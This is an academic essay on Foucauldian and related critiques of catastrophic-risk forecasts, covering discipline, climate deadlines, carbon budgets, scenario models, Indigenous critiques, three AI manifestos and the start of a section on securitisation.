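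Foucault used "discipline" to mean shaping people's conduct through norms, monitoring and training, so that they govern themselves as required. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975) he described the rules for a French town struck by plague at the end of the seventeenth century. Officials locked each family in its house. Every day an inspector called the residents to their windows by name and recorded who was ill or missing. Foucault's other example was the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which inmates can't tell whether a guard is watching and so behave as if one always is.

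In his lectures of 1977–78, Foucault contrasted how governments managed the plague with how they managed smallpox in the eighteenth century. Administrators recorded how many people caught smallpox, at what age, and how many died, and they estimated the risk of inoculation. They didn't have to watch every household. They accepted that some people would fall ill and tried to keep the number within limits. Foucault called this way of governing "security". He had already introduced a broader term, "biopolitics", for politics concerned with the births, deaths and health of a whole population. His term "governmentality" covers the knowledge and techniques by which governments and others steer a population's conduct.

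Most catastrophic-risk forecasts are more like the smallpox tables, which described a population, than the plague register, which tracked individuals. The Lancet Commission, for example, could add up healthy years of life to 2100 without knowing anything about any individual. This is a fairly pure form of biopolitics, but it isn't yet discipline. Anyone who claims that such a forecast disciplines people has to show how a figure for a population changes what particular people do.

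Extinction is also hard to fit into Foucault's scheme, as he recognized. In a lecture in March 1976, he said that a state with nuclear weapons can destroy the life it claims to protect. *The Power to Kill Life Itself*, an article on Foucault and human extinction, suggests that this problem led him to drop his theory of biopolitics soon afterwards, but describes this explanation as speculative.

### From dangerous people to risk factors

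The French sociologist Robert Castel's essay "From Dangerousness to Risk" (1991) describes one way statistics are applied to individuals. Psychiatrists used to examine patients to judge whether they were dangerous. Newer systems instead combined abstract factors. In the 1970s French authorities began to screen infants by computer, using medical facts and social ones, such as the mother's age and marital status. If enough factors were present, a specialist visited the family, even if nobody had noticed anything wrong with the child.

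Castel feared that administrators could now direct the lives of people they had never met. But he thought this was a departure from discipline, because nobody had to watch or train the person concerned. His work supports the claim that risk assessment can direct people's lives, but not that people internalise the assessment and police themselves.

François Ewald, Foucault's former assistant, studied insurance. Before 1898, an injured French worker usually had to prove that the employer was at fault. Insurers treated accidents as a regular and predictable cost of industry, and a law of that year gave workers compensation without proof of fault. Aradau and van Munster (2007) draw on this history in *Governing terrorism through risk*. They argue that insurance protected workers from destitution but also replaced demands to reorganise work.

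Ewald later argued that insurance can't handle some dangers, because the damage would be irreversible and scientists can't estimate how likely it is. Decision-makers then turn to precaution, which he thought obliged them to imagine the worst and take even far-fetched warnings seriously. The sociologist Pat O'Malley doubts that precaution works this way in practice (*Uncertain Governance and Resilient Subjects in the Risk Society*, 2013). Precautionary rules have also prompted research into suspect technologies and started discussions between scientists, companies and elected politicians.

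### Three ways of acting before the event

The geographer Ben Anderson (2010), in *Preemption, precaution, preparedness*, distinguishes three "logics" by which governments act on disasters that have not happened.

In precaution, a government acts on an identified threat before the damage becomes irreversible, even if the science is uncertain. Anderson's example is carbon offsetting, in which a company compensates for its emissions by paying for a reduction elsewhere, usually in a poorer country.

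Pre-emption means acting before a definite threat has formed, by changing the situation rather than stopping a process already under way. Anderson's main example is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. The 2002 US security strategy had called for action against threats "before they are fully formed". The invasion is an imperfect example because the American and British governments also claimed that Iraq already had forbidden weapons, and such weapons would have been a definite threat.

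A government that practises preparedness assumes that a disaster may happen and tries to limit the consequences. Anderson's example is British planning under the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, which has included rest centres for evacuees and spare communication systems for businesses.

These three approaches make very different demands on people. A company that buys offsets can carry on much as before. The American forecast subjected Iraqis to an invasion rather than teaching them to regulate their own conduct. Preparedness comes closest to discipline, because it works through training and rehearsal. *Detouring* (2026), an anthropological article about fun in disaster preparedness, sums up the usual criticism when it describes experts making the future "a site of intervention, discipline and subject-formation".

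Anderson gives an example of how a rehearsal can affect its participants. In June 2001, twelve former senior officials spent two days playing members of the US National Security Council in Dark Winter, an exercise in which terrorists had released smallpox in shopping malls in three American cities. The players were shocked at how badly prepared the country was. Their experience became testimony at congressional hearings, and the exercise helped create a sense of urgency about bioterrorism. The imagined catastrophe changed what people did, but those people were well-connected insiders who had volunteered.

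### Risk society and the war on terror

In *Risk Society*, published in German in 1986, the sociologist Ulrich Beck argued that industrial societies had entered a new phase. Earlier risks, such as factory accidents, were local and frequent enough for experts to calculate and insurers to cover. Nuclear accidents and climate change can cross borders, last for generations and do damage that nobody could pay for. Beck thought that authorities who claimed to control such dangers were pretending, and he hoped that public awareness of this would make decisions about technology more democratic. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, he included terrorism among these dangers.

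Aradau and van Munster agree that the attacks exposed the limits of calculation, but reject Beck's conclusion. Governments and companies still tried to know the future, by collecting more data, watching more people and inventing new ways to price the danger. Many American insurers said after the attacks that they could no longer cover terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share their losses for a limited time. Yet private companies kept selling the cover, and passed some catastrophe risks to investors. O'Malley adds that Beck misunderstood insurance, since fire insurers made steady profits without actuarial tables well into the twentieth century.

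Beck was partly right about this, though. Congress has repeatedly renewed its temporary scheme, which suggests that private insurers still don't want to carry the largest losses alone.

The deeper disagreement is about what a risk is. Beck treated catastrophic risks as real products of technology that societies then interpret. Aradau and van Munster treat risk as a way of organising problems so that someone can act on them. They identify four ideas that guide action against terrorism: no level of risk is acceptable, planners should assume the worst case, the damage would be irreversible, and suspects have to show that they are harmless. The British government held foreign terrorist suspects without trial in Belmarsh prison, and the evidence against one of them might be a pair of boots donated to Chechen rebels. The case shows a forecast of catastrophe changing how a state treated particular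 people.

Aradau and van Munster have better evidence for the effects on suspects than on everyone else. They say that citizens, too, had to become vigilant and watch one another for suspicious behaviour. Governments certainly asked for this, but the article doesn't investigate whether many people did it, or went on doing it after a few months.

The philosopher Frédéric Neyrat applies a similar analysis to the environment in *The Biopolitics of Catastrophe* (2016). He describes a form of government that tries to avert some disasters and erase the traces of others. He argues that this focus on the disasters themselves prevents a politics that would act on the causes of environmental damage.

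Climate policy gives Neyrat some support. *Rendering climate change governable by risk* (Oels 2013) studied how governments framed climate risk from 1988 to 2010, and found that from 2007 they increasingly aimed to prepare for impacts that officials regarded as inevitable. But Britain also acted on a cause of climate change, the burning of coal. It passed its Climate Change Act in 2008 and closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024. Neyrat might answer that the economic system behind coal burning remains. He would then be claiming that governments haven't acted on the causes he considers fundamental, which is much easier to defend than the claim that they can't act on causes at all.

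### The critics of existential-risk research

Davidson (2022), in *Extinctiopolitics*, compares the outlook of researchers who study human extinction with Foucault's biopolitics. A biopolitical state tries to improve the life of an existing population, whereas the aim of "extinctiopolitics" is to optimise the future life of humanity by predicting and preventing whatever might end it. Davidson also borrows Freud's idea of a screen memory, which hides a more disturbing memory. He argues that the image of the whole species dying together brings the climate crisis to mind but hides capitalism's part in it.

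Davidson's comparison points to a real difference, since most of the people existential-risk researchers hope to protect don't exist yet and can't correct anyone who speaks for them. He is less careful in describing the forecasts, and attributes to both Bostrom and Ord the view that humanity has a one-in-six chance of extinction within a century. The figure is Ord's alone, and it also covers outcomes other than extinction.

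In the chapter *Endgame Philosophy* of *Calamity Theory*, Woods and Schuster (2021) examine Bostrom's 2002 paper, which classifies the genocide of a single people as a "local" disaster and therefore not an existential risk. They also discuss a graph of world population in his 2013 paper, where he remarks that two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register". They object that people who commit genocide often want to permanently change who counts as human, and that this aim ought to matter to a theory about humanity's lasting prospects.

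Bostrom complained that scholars neglected human extinction, citing a database search that found about 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. When Woods and Schuster repeated the search in March 2020, they found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction, but 7,166 on genocide. They say existential-risk researchers had largely ignored the work on genocide.

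This is good evidence that a definition affects what people pay attention to. It doesn't show that Bostrom thinks genocide unimportant, because excluding a horror from a category doesn't mean ranking it below everything in that category. Woods and Schuster also overstate how narrow the field is. They write that nobody in it seems to have studied what the extinction of other animals might show about human extinction, but two years before their book appeared, Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors had compared their limit on natural risk with the extinction rates of other mammals.

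Woods and Schuster's discussion of Bostrom's view of technology bears more directly on discipline. Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach a "posthuman" condition, with far longer lives and greater intelligence, as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a peaceful and contented society that chose to stay as it was permanently would have suffered one. Anyone who adopted the definition would have to regard declining the technology as unsafe conduct, which is the second step in the argument about discipline. Woods and Schuster show that Bostrom's text contains this step, but they don't show that any school, employer or government has taught it.

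### Changes in conduct

Much of this literature analyses language. To show that a forecast disciplined people, a researcher would need to find that their behaviour changed after it appeared, that people who had not encountered it did not change in the same way, and that a norm or monitoring explained the difference. None of the works above makes this comparison for an extinction forecast.

There are reasons to expect forecasts to have weak effects on the public. In the public survey that accompanied the forecasting tournament, estimates of extinction from AI collapsed after respondents saw the odds of some rare events. People can't have organised much of their lives around a figure they gave up so easily. Anderson himself has raised the possibility that forecasts leave people indifferent. In a talk about "being bored by the event to come", announced in Mid Sweden University's *Ben Anderson*,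 he asks what follows when people fail to respond to imagined disasters.

Even compulsory training can lead people to resist rather than discipline themselves. In June 1955 police arrested the Catholic activist Dorothy Day and more than two dozen others who sat outdoors near New York's City Hall during the Operation Alert civil defense drill. The protesters thought the drill made nuclear war look survivable and so more acceptable. By 1960 hundreds were refusing to take shelter, and the government held the last drill in 1961. The forecast had strongly affected the protesters, who feared nuclear war at least as much as the planners did, but they drew their own conclusions about how to behave.

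Governments can also want different kinds of citizen. O'Malley describes one who is prudent and avoids danger, and another who is permanently anxious. In the early 2000s, armies and businesses began to promote a third through "resilience" training, meant to help people do well in unpredictable conditions. A pandemic forecast could support any of the three, so its content alone doesn't determine which kind of citizen officials will ask people to become.

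Discipline is easier to find among organisations. California's AI law penalises large developers that break their own published safety frameworks. The state sets this requirement, but companies do much of the monitoring themselves. This is very close to what Foucault meant by discipline, except that the law disciplines the companies that might cause the danger rather than the public it is meant to protect. British councils and hospitals are in a similar position when they plan for the disasters in the national register. Most other people probably feel a forecast's effects through prices, rules and services, and may never hear of the forecast itself.

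### Which steering is justified?

Proof that a forecast changed people's conduct would not show that anything was wrong. The American philosopher Nancy Fraser made a general version of this objection in "Foucault on Modern Power" (1981). She admired Foucault's account of how schools, clinics and prisons shape people. But she argued that every society constrains its members, and that he called so many kinds of constraint "power" that his readers could not tell the acceptable kinds from the rest. He also declined to use ideas such as rights and legitimacy, which people ordinarily use to tell them apart. Fraser asked why, on his account, anyone should resist domination rather than submit to it.

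The objection matters for judging the campaign against smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980. Health workers searched from house to house, isolated the sick and vaccinated everyone near them. In the campaign's last years in South Asia, some of them vaccinated people by force. All of this was power over conduct in Foucault's sense. Anyone who praises the searches but condemns the force needs a reason, such as consent or proportion, and Foucault's histories don't supply one.

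Foucault gave a partial answer in interviews near the end of his life. He said power is present in all human relationships and isn't bad in itself. He distinguished it from domination, where the relationship is so fixed that the weaker side has almost no means of changing it. He saw nothing wrong with people who know more telling others what to do, as teachers do with students, provided that their authority isn't arbitrary. His defenders add that he never set out to write a theory of justice. He helped people see that they could change a practice by showing that it has a history, and he left them to decide whether to change it.

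Foucault's distinction suggests a test for forecasts, which is whether the people affected can question the assessment, refuse what officials ask of them and get the rule changed. New Yorkers eventually managed this with the shelter drills, though some were arrested. The men in Belmarsh had much less chance, because they had to prove that they were not dangerous. The test is useful, but it doesn't fully answer Fraser. Anyone who prefers relationships that people can change already values freedom, and a theorist who relies on that value ought to say so and defend it. The test also doesn't settle how much restriction a given danger warrants. A two-week quarantine may be right even if the people in it have no way out.

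Anderson, aware of the problem, warns critics against "facile denunciation" of every attempt to act on the future, and asks whose lives a measure protects and whose it abandons or destroys. Bigo, a political sociologist in Foucault's tradition, goes further in *The Future Perfect of Suspicion and Prediction as a Dispositive of Security* (2024) by distinguishing between kinds of forecast. He considers some environmental and nuclear scenarios well founded because they rest on risk analysis and scientific consensus, and he notes that they call for changes in how societies are governed. He contrasts them with scenarios of global civil war or of machines replacing humanity. He argues that in security work, fear of such scenarios leads officials to list suspicious individuals and punish people for what they might do.

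So at least one Foucauldian does apply standards. He looks at the quality of the evidence and at whether the response targets structures or persons. A response can meet one standard but not the other. Contact tracing in an epidemic rests on good science but consists largely of making lists of people. Most of those people have done nothing wrong, and the authorities restrict some of them because they might infect others.

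### Apocalypse without forecasters

Political movements can also use fear of catastrophe to steer people, without any official assessment. In *Reactionary Governmentality* (2026), de Orellana and Michelsen argue that apocalypticism is a core mechanism of the New Right, a loose group of nationalist and anti-liberal movements. Its thinkers expect liberalism to cause a complete collapse, and they discuss how to avoid or hasten it and what kind of order should follow. According to de Orellana and Michelsen, these thinkers want a hierarchy in which birth determines a person's place.

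The threat also has everyday political uses. Parts of the New Right favour free markets, while others want the state to protect a people defined by ancestry and culture. De Orellana and Michelsen argue that the expected collapse holds the two together because it lets leaders postpone settling their disagreements and answering for broken promises until the emergency is over. The threat can do this without a probability, a panel of experts or a model. The article is about the movement's ideas and ambitions, so it doesn't show how far those ideas have changed the way supporters live.

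Bigo similarly sees right-wing parties turning from celebration of the past to fear of an apocalyptic future. The left uses such fears too, and Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, points out that political movements, especially climate activists, often invoke the end of the world to advance their causes. Activists can use warnings from official science against the governments that commissioned it, as the school strikers did with the IPCC's report on 1.5°C.

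If governments stopped publishing catastrophic-risk forecasts, leaders could still govern through fear of catastrophe, and the public would have fewer figures to set against their claims. An official forecast improves on a prophecy of collapse only when its method is open and the forecaster has to revise it. Astronomers let their warning about asteroid 2024 YR4 lapse when new observations came in, but those in the New Right who predict a collapse without giving a date never have to withdraw the prediction. Forecasters who give a probability of extinction by 2100 do name a date, but it is too distant to make them much easier to hold to account.

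## Do forecasts take politics out of decisions?

Even a forecast that changes nobody's daily conduct could change what people think there is to argue about. Political theorists use the term depoliticisation for presenting a matter of contested values as one of technical necessity, and so removing it from open dispute. Critics of catastrophic-risk forecasts have good evidence that people present contested matters this way, but much less evidence that anyone stopped arguing. Most of their cases come from climate policy, where forecasts have had decades to affect public debate.

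### A threat to everyone

Erik Swyngedouw, a geographer at the University of Manchester, set out the best-known version of the charge in "Apocalypse Forever?" (2010). He accepts climate science and objects to how governments, experts and many campaigners talk about it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On the usual account, climate change threatens everyone.
2. The victim is therefore "humanity" as a whole, and divisions of class and wealth hardly matter.
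3. The enemy is an excess of carbon dioxide, which appears as an intruder from outside society rather than a product of how people run their economy.
4. The remedy is therefore to manage carbon dioxide, with carbon markets, new technology and greener shopping.
5. Managing a gas is a job for experts and officials.

He concludes that administration replaces dispute over how to organise society, including who owns its resources and whether its economy must keep growing. He calls this condition "post-political", a term that philosophers such as Slavoj Žižek also use. Politics in this sense means conflict over the basic order of a society. A vote on the level of a carbon tax doesn't count, because it doesn't challenge that order.

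Carbon markets fit the description well. A company pays the same for a tonne of carbon dioxide whether it came from a luxury or a necessity, so the price doesn't reflect who emitted it or why. In a lecture reported by the European Center for Populism Studies (ECPS, 2025), Swyngedouw attributed nearly half of energy-related emissions to the top tenth of emitters and 0.2 percent to the poorest tenth.

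The premise about "humanity" is weaker. The UN climate convention of 1992 gives countries "common but differentiated responsibilities", and negotiators have argued ever since about who must cut emissions the most and who should pay.

The dispute also continued while Swyngedouw was writing. In June 2009 the US House of Representatives voted 219 to 212 for a bill to cap emissions, which died in the Senate a year later. In December 2009 tens of thousands of people marched outside the UN climate talks in Copenhagen, and police detained more than 900 in one day. Paul Chatterton, David Featherstone and Paul Routledge studied those protests in a 2013 article and found activists who openly treated climate change as a conflict over power and resources. The geographer James McCarthy objected in a paper published the same year, titled "We Have Never Been 'Post-political'".

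Conflict over climate policy has continued. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012, and a new government that had campaigned against it abolished it in 2014. In 2018 French yellow vest protesters forced their government to drop a rise in fuel tax. In 2025 Canada ended its consumer carbon charge, and British Conservatives promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. Right-wing populists don't always reject climate policy outright, and campaigners should expect them to reshape and co-opt it too, according to a blog post from Leeds Beckett University (2025).

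Swyngedouw can reply that none of these fights touched the basic order of society. That defends his argument, but it changes his conclusion from the claim that forecasts ended political conflict to the claim that they have not produced the conflict over capitalism he wants. The absence of that conflict could have other explanations, including that most voters don't want it.

He has also conceded that the climate consensus had little influence on governments. *The Non-political Politics of Climate Change*, a short commentary based on his earlier work, describes climate concerns falling to the "backburner" while governments focused on restarting growth. He would say this shows where their priorities always lay. But it also suggests that something other than forecasts of catastrophe kept the economic order off the agenda, since governments could protect that order even while ignoring the forecasts.

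### Are radical activists depoliticised too?

In *(Il)liberal Climate Populism*, Swyngedouw (2022) later extended the charge to many of the people who protest against governments. He argues that most mainstream and many radical ways of talking about climate change have the same form as right-wing populism. Nationalist populists imagine a united people threatened by an outsider and failed by an elite. In the climate version, humanity replaces the people and greenhouse gases replace the outsider. In the 2025 lecture, he invited his audience to replace the word "migrant" with "CO₂" and notice how little else changed.

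The essay names Extinction Rebellion and Youth for Climate, two protest movements that call on political and economic elites to listen to scientists. Swyngedouw thinks asking elites to act leaves them in charge. He also complains that climate campaigners describe a disaster to avoid but not a society they would like to live in.

Swyngedouw was blunter in an interview, *Our Only Hope is the Making of Humanity* (Swyngedouw and Kilpatrick, 2021). He called Extinction Rebellion's protests "hysterical acting out", by which he meant, following the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, that the protesters challenge an authority in a way that confirms it. He contrasted them with Occupy, the 2011 movement against economic inequality. According to Swyngedouw, when Bill Clinton asked what Occupy wanted, some of its spokespeople answered, "What we want, you cannot give." He still thought people should support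 Extinction Rebellion unconditionally, but he wanted its members to name the society they hoped for. His own name for it was communism, though he admitted that nobody knows what a communist society would look like today.

The British branch of Extinction Rebellion headed one of its demands "Beyond Politics", which gives his view some support. But the demand was for a citizens' assembly in which ordinary people would decide how to cut emissions, so the political argument would continue there.

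The comparison with populism shows less than it seems to, because a true account of a problem can have the same structure as a false one. Carbon dioxide does warm the planet, whereas populists use migrants as scapegoats. Swyngedouw's test for real politics also excludes too much. He counts the American civil rights movement as a success, but its leaders took their demands to Congress and the president, who enacted the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Voting Rights Act of 1965. If appealing to people in power disqualifies Extinction Rebellion, it ought to disqualify the civil rights movement too.

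The explanation for the activists' supposed failure is harder to assess. In *Enjoying climate change*, Pohl and Swyngedouw (2023) attribute the gap between knowing and acting to "enjoyment", which they find in both the official consensus and the activism. People may well be more attached to their present lives than they admit. But if protest and compliance both count as signs of that attachment, it is hard to see what activists could do that would count against the theory.

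### Deadlines

Deadlines are a more concrete mechanism. After the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C, newspapers and campaigners announced that the world had twelve years to prevent catastrophe. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes how a temperature target became a carbon budget and then a fixed date.

A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a given limit. From the start of 2018, the IPCC's main estimate for 1.5°C was 420 billion tonnes for a two-in-three chance of staying within the limit and 580 billion for an even chance. Emissions were about 42 billion tonnes a year, so at that rate the budget would last

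420 / 42 = 10 years, or 580 / 42 ≈ 14 years.

Measuring past warming in another way raised the larger budget to 770 billion tonnes, or about 18 years of emissions. The popular figure of twelve years matches none of these estimates because it was the time from 2018 to 2030, the year by which emissions had fallen by about 45 percent in the IPCC's pathways.

The difference between ten years and fourteen depends entirely on what chance of failure someone will accept. That is a question about values, and so is which countries may use up the budget. A campaigner or minister who says only that science gives us twelve years leaves out both questions. This fits the strict definition of depoliticisation, at least in how the forecast is presented.

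Mike Hulme, a Cambridge geographer who helped write the paper on deadlines, had been collecting such cases. In *Deadline-ism* (Hulme, 2016), he looked back at a campaign by the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, which announced on 1 August 2008 that the world had 100 months to avoid climate disaster. That period ended on 1 December 2016, and Hulme asked how anyone would know whether the disaster had been averted. He later invited nine writers to consider whether it was too late to stop dangerous climate change. In his introduction to their essays, *Is it too late (to stop dangerous climate change)?* (Hulme, 2019), he asked what it might be too late for, and for whom.

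A warning can prove accurate even after its deadline has passed. Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) cites a 2017 *Nature* essay in which seven prominent climate figures wrote that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions rose or even stayed level beyond 2020. Emissions did rise again after a dip during the pandemic, and the UN Environment Programme now expects warming to pass 1.5°C within about a decade. The warning therefore looks fairly accurate, at least for the stricter goal of 1.5°C. But further cuts would still matter after that point, because 1.7°C would do less harm than 2°C, and a countdown to zero doesn't show that.

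Asayama and colleagues wanted the IPCC to take responsibility for its report and openly challenge the deadline. The IPCC rarely enters such arguments as a body, but Myles Allen, a physicist who helped write the report, publicly warned protesters in 2019 against talk of twelve years to climate breakdown.

Their paper also contains the best evidence that deadlines don't silence people, because it credits the twelve-year deadline with helping to set off the school strikes, Extinction Rebellion and the Green New Deal. The Green New Deal, a resolution that Democrats introduced in the US Congress in February 2019, cited the IPCC's findings and called for guaranteed jobs, health care and affordable housing. Swyngedouw's argument implies that a forecast of universal catastrophe would prevent such proposals to reorganise society. That September, the Swedish school striker Greta Thunberg gave Congress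 a copy of the IPCC report in place of prepared testimony.

Campaigners have also used IPCC figures against governments in court. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order, won by the environmental group Urgenda, requiring the Netherlands to cut its emissions by at least 25 percent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. That was the low end of the 25 to 40 percent range the IPCC had published for developed countries in 2007. Critics complained that judges had taken a political decision away from parliament. The case can count for either side, since citizens used a forecast to challenge their government, but won because the court treated the low end of a range from expert scenarios as a legal minimum.

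### Futures inside the models

Scenario models affect politics less visibly than deadlines do. Research teams run these models, and the IPCC reviews the results. A typical model combines simplified accounts of the economy, energy, land use and climate. The modeller sets a temperature limit, and the program searches for the cheapest way to meet it.

By the early 2010s, most of the resulting scenarios relied on removing carbon dioxide from the air, known as "negative emissions". The favoured method was to grow plants, burn them for energy, capture the carbon dioxide and bury it. In 2015 the climate scientist Kevin Anderson counted 400 scenarios in the IPCC's collection with at least an even chance of holding warming to 2°C. Of these, 344 assumed large-scale removal, although nobody had done it on anything like that scale.

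Part of the reason is the discount rate that the models apply to future costs. Suppose that avoiding a tonne of emissions in 2020 costs $50, while removing a tonne in 2070 will cost $200. With a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the later cost counts in 2020 as

200 / 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ $17,

so the model puts off the work. With a rate of 1 percent the later cost counts as about $122, and the model cuts emissions now. How much a cost to people in 2070 should matter today is a moral question, but a minister who reads the finished scenario sees only a line on a graph.

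Beck and Mahony argued in *The IPCC and the politics of anticipation* (2017) that, after the Paris Agreement, such projections were starting to work as a kind of regulatory science, meaning science that officials use to set rules. This makes it hard for the IPCC to claim to be neutral. In *The politics of anticipation* (2018), they wrote that scenarios have a "world-making" power and may shape the world "in their own image".

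Sweden has begun to put part of the modelled scenarios into practice. Its net-zero target for 2045 allows up to 15 percentage points of the cut to come from measures that include burning plants and burying the carbon dioxide. In 2025 Stockholm's heating company decided, with state support, to build a facility that should capture 800,000 tonnes a year. Capturing eight billion tonnes a year, the top of the IPCC's range for this method in 2050, would take 10,000 such facilities. Growing the fuel would also take land, and the graph does not show the people who farm that land now.

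Critics, including Anderson, worried that governments would delay emissions cuts because models projected carbon removal later. This may have happened, but it is hard to show because governments were delaying cuts long before models included carbon removal. After the criticism, the range of scenarios widened. The IPCC's 2018 report highlighted four pathways to 1.5°C, one of which used no bioenergy with carbon capture because it assumed much lower energy demand. The change was partial, since the report's scenarios still assumed continued economic growth. It shows that experts can reopen a choice their models had closed, though this dispute took place mostly in scientific journals.

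### From "which way?" to "what risk?"

Andy Stirling, who drew the distinction between opening up and closing down, thinks the narrowing starts with the question an assessor is asked. In a talk to the European Food Safety Authority, *Looking to the Future of Food Governance* (Stirling, 2015), he described this narrowing as a move "from 'Which Way?' to 'What Risk?'".

His example was seeds. Farmers and scientists can improve crops in many ways, including conventional hybrids, breeding programmes that farmers help run, open sharing of seed and genetic engineering. A society could debate which of these to support, but a regulator usually gets one product from one of them and has to decide whether it is safe, safe enough, or at least no worse than the least safe product already in use. By then the argument is only about means, because whoever chose the route has already settled the ends.

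Even the narrower question may have no single answer. Stirling showed that published estimates of the harm done by coal, nuclear, wind and other energy sources vary so widely that someone could use the literature to justify any of these sources. He wanted experts to give "plural and conditional" advice instead of a single verdict. He had tried this in 2001 with twelve advisers to the British government on genetically modified (GM) crops, mapping how each of them rated organic, low-input, intensive and GM farming.

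The AI laws described earlier fit Stirling's pattern. California's, for example, lets developers decide which systems to build and for what purpose. Legislators asked how dangerous a model might be, so a wish for a different kind of technology was irrelevant to their question.

Governments can still ask both how safe a technology is and whether to use it at all. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the German government asked its reactor safety commission to examine the country's plants. It also set up an ethics commission, whose members included clergy and the sociologist Ulrich Beck, to consider whether Germany should use nuclear power. The safety commission found the plants fairly robust compared with Fukushima. The ethics commission recommended phasing out nuclear power within a decade, and parliament voted to do so that summer. People still disagree about whether this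 was wise, especially since Germany was burning a great deal of coal, but parliament clearly did not base its decision on the safety assessment alone.

### Whose crisis is new?

In "Against Crisis Epistemology" (2021), the philosopher Kyle Powys Whyte, a member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation, criticizes forecasts of unprecedented danger on different grounds, arguing that claims of crisis have long served colonial power. People who believe they face something new assume the past has little to teach them. If they also believe it is urgent, they may think there is no time to ask for consent. Those who took Indigenous land often saw themselves as responding to an emergency and regarded the harm they did as regrettable but necessary.

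American flood control is an example of this pattern. After severe floods along the Missouri River in 1943, Congress approved a series of large dams. One of them, the Garrison Dam in North Dakota, flooded about a quarter of the Fort Berthold reservation in the 1950s, including most of its farmland, and forced most of its Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara residents to move. The dam protected towns downstream from a real danger, but it did so by flooding towns on the reservation.

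Whyte also argues that climate change is not new to everyone, because many Indigenous peoples have already lived through forced removal to unfamiliar climates and the loss of the plants and animals they depended on. Swyngedouw similarly says that for many people the catastrophe has already happened, but Whyte's claim is easier to check because he is more specific about who did what to whom.

A recent case supports him. Norway approved large wind farms on the Fosen peninsula, on winter pastures that Sámi reindeer herders use. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the permits violated the herders' right to practise their culture, and observed that the state could have pursued its green transition in ways that harmed them less. The herders could fight the decision only after the state had acted on it. The turbines were already running when the court ruled, and they kept running while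 the parties negotiated.

All of this is consistent with climate change being urgent, and Whyte doesn't claim otherwise. In "Too Late for Indigenous Climate Justice" (2020), written for Hulme's collection, he argues that consent, trust and accountability take a long time to build, and that societies that never built them can't do so in a hurry. Fast action will therefore probably harm Indigenous peoples, but slow action exposes them to more warming, and he offers no easy solution. Even if a government now has no time to consult them, the forecast doesn't excuse its failure to do so in the decades when it had time.

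### Three manifestos about AI

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, looked for a similar narrowing in arguments about artificial intelligence. They compared one manifesto from each of three camps on its vision of the future, its view of the social order, the role it gives to science and technology, and how much power over the outcome it attributes to people.

*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, warns that AI more intelligent than humans would probably wipe out humanity, and calls for an international "off switch". The investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* presents technology and free markets as the only way to prosperity, and regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute, a group critical of the AI industry, wants affected communities to help direct research and be free to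 refuse harmful systems.

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three treat the technology's course as settled unless people adopt the author's remedy. The predicted outcomes are extinction without a global halt, stagnation without free markets, and deeper inequality without a redistribution of power. Oldenburg and Papyshev think governments have begun to write such assumptions into policy, and they recommend trials, monitoring and frequent revision instead.

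The word "unless" weakens the finding. Someone who says that a bridge will collapse unless engineers repair it isn't treating the collapse as settled. The research institute's warning is a rough conditional forecast, meant to get governments to choose differently. The label fits the third text least, because it explicitly rejects the idea that AI is inevitable. The comparison does support the narrower claim that each manifesto offers readers one acceptable remedy and says little for any other. Andreessen goes furthest, dismissing critics as "Luddites" or "communists".

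One text per camp is also too little to show what a camp believes. People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about whether to halt development, slow it or make it safer, and organisations are least likely to dwell on such disagreements in a manifesto. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot and say they cannot explain how these ideas reach policymakers. Their reading of the law is also sometimes uncharitable. They claim that the EU's AI Act rests on the assumption that officials can label risks once and for all, but the Act allows the European Commission to revise both its list of high-risk uses and its computing threshold.

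The three manifestos contradict each other on almost everything, and each was written to win a public argument, so it is hard to argue that they take politics out of decisions. Someone who read only one of them might consider fewer possible futures, but a government hears from all three camps.

### Where politics does disappear

The criticism that forecasts depoliticise decisions is truer of expert bodies than of public life. The French protesters of 2018 argued about a fuel tax, not about the discount rate in a climate model. Most voters have never heard of the choice between an even chance and a two-in-three chance of meeting a temperature limit, and British officials choose the scenarios for the national risk register in a confidential process. Choosing a discount rate, a probability or a set of scenarios means deciding how much harm to accept and who should bear it. Small groups of specialists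 make these decisions, often for good practical reasons, and the public receives them as technical results.

Public conflict doesn't necessarily expose the value judgements in a forecast. People can fight for years over a target without asking about the assumptions behind it, and opponents who reject the science altogether have little reason to examine them. To find out whether a forecast has depoliticised a decision, it is therefore more useful to look for the value judgements in the calculation and ask who was able to challenge them than to count protests.

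Politics is also present within these bodies. Government delegates approve the summary of each IPCC report line by line, in closed session. In Berlin in April 2014, the draft summary on how to cut emissions included charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The charts were directly relevant to who had caused the problem and who should pay, and some delegations objected to them. The delegates removed the charts from the summary, but the scientists kept the material in the much longer full report.

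## Do forecasts of extinction license emergency powers?

A government that declares an emergency takes questions of values out of politics openly, by claiming that the danger is too great for the usual rules, whereas experts do so quietly when they settle such questions inside a calculation. A forecast of human extinction could in principle support almost any such claim of emergency, because few measures look worse than extinction. In practice, governments have mostly taken emergency powers in response to disasters that had already begun. Warnings of more remote catastrophes have tended to lead to symbolic declarations, ordinary regulation or no action.

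### How a danger becomes a matter of security

Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School of security studies, set out the theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They contrasted securitisation with normal politics, in which interest groups bargain within established rules.

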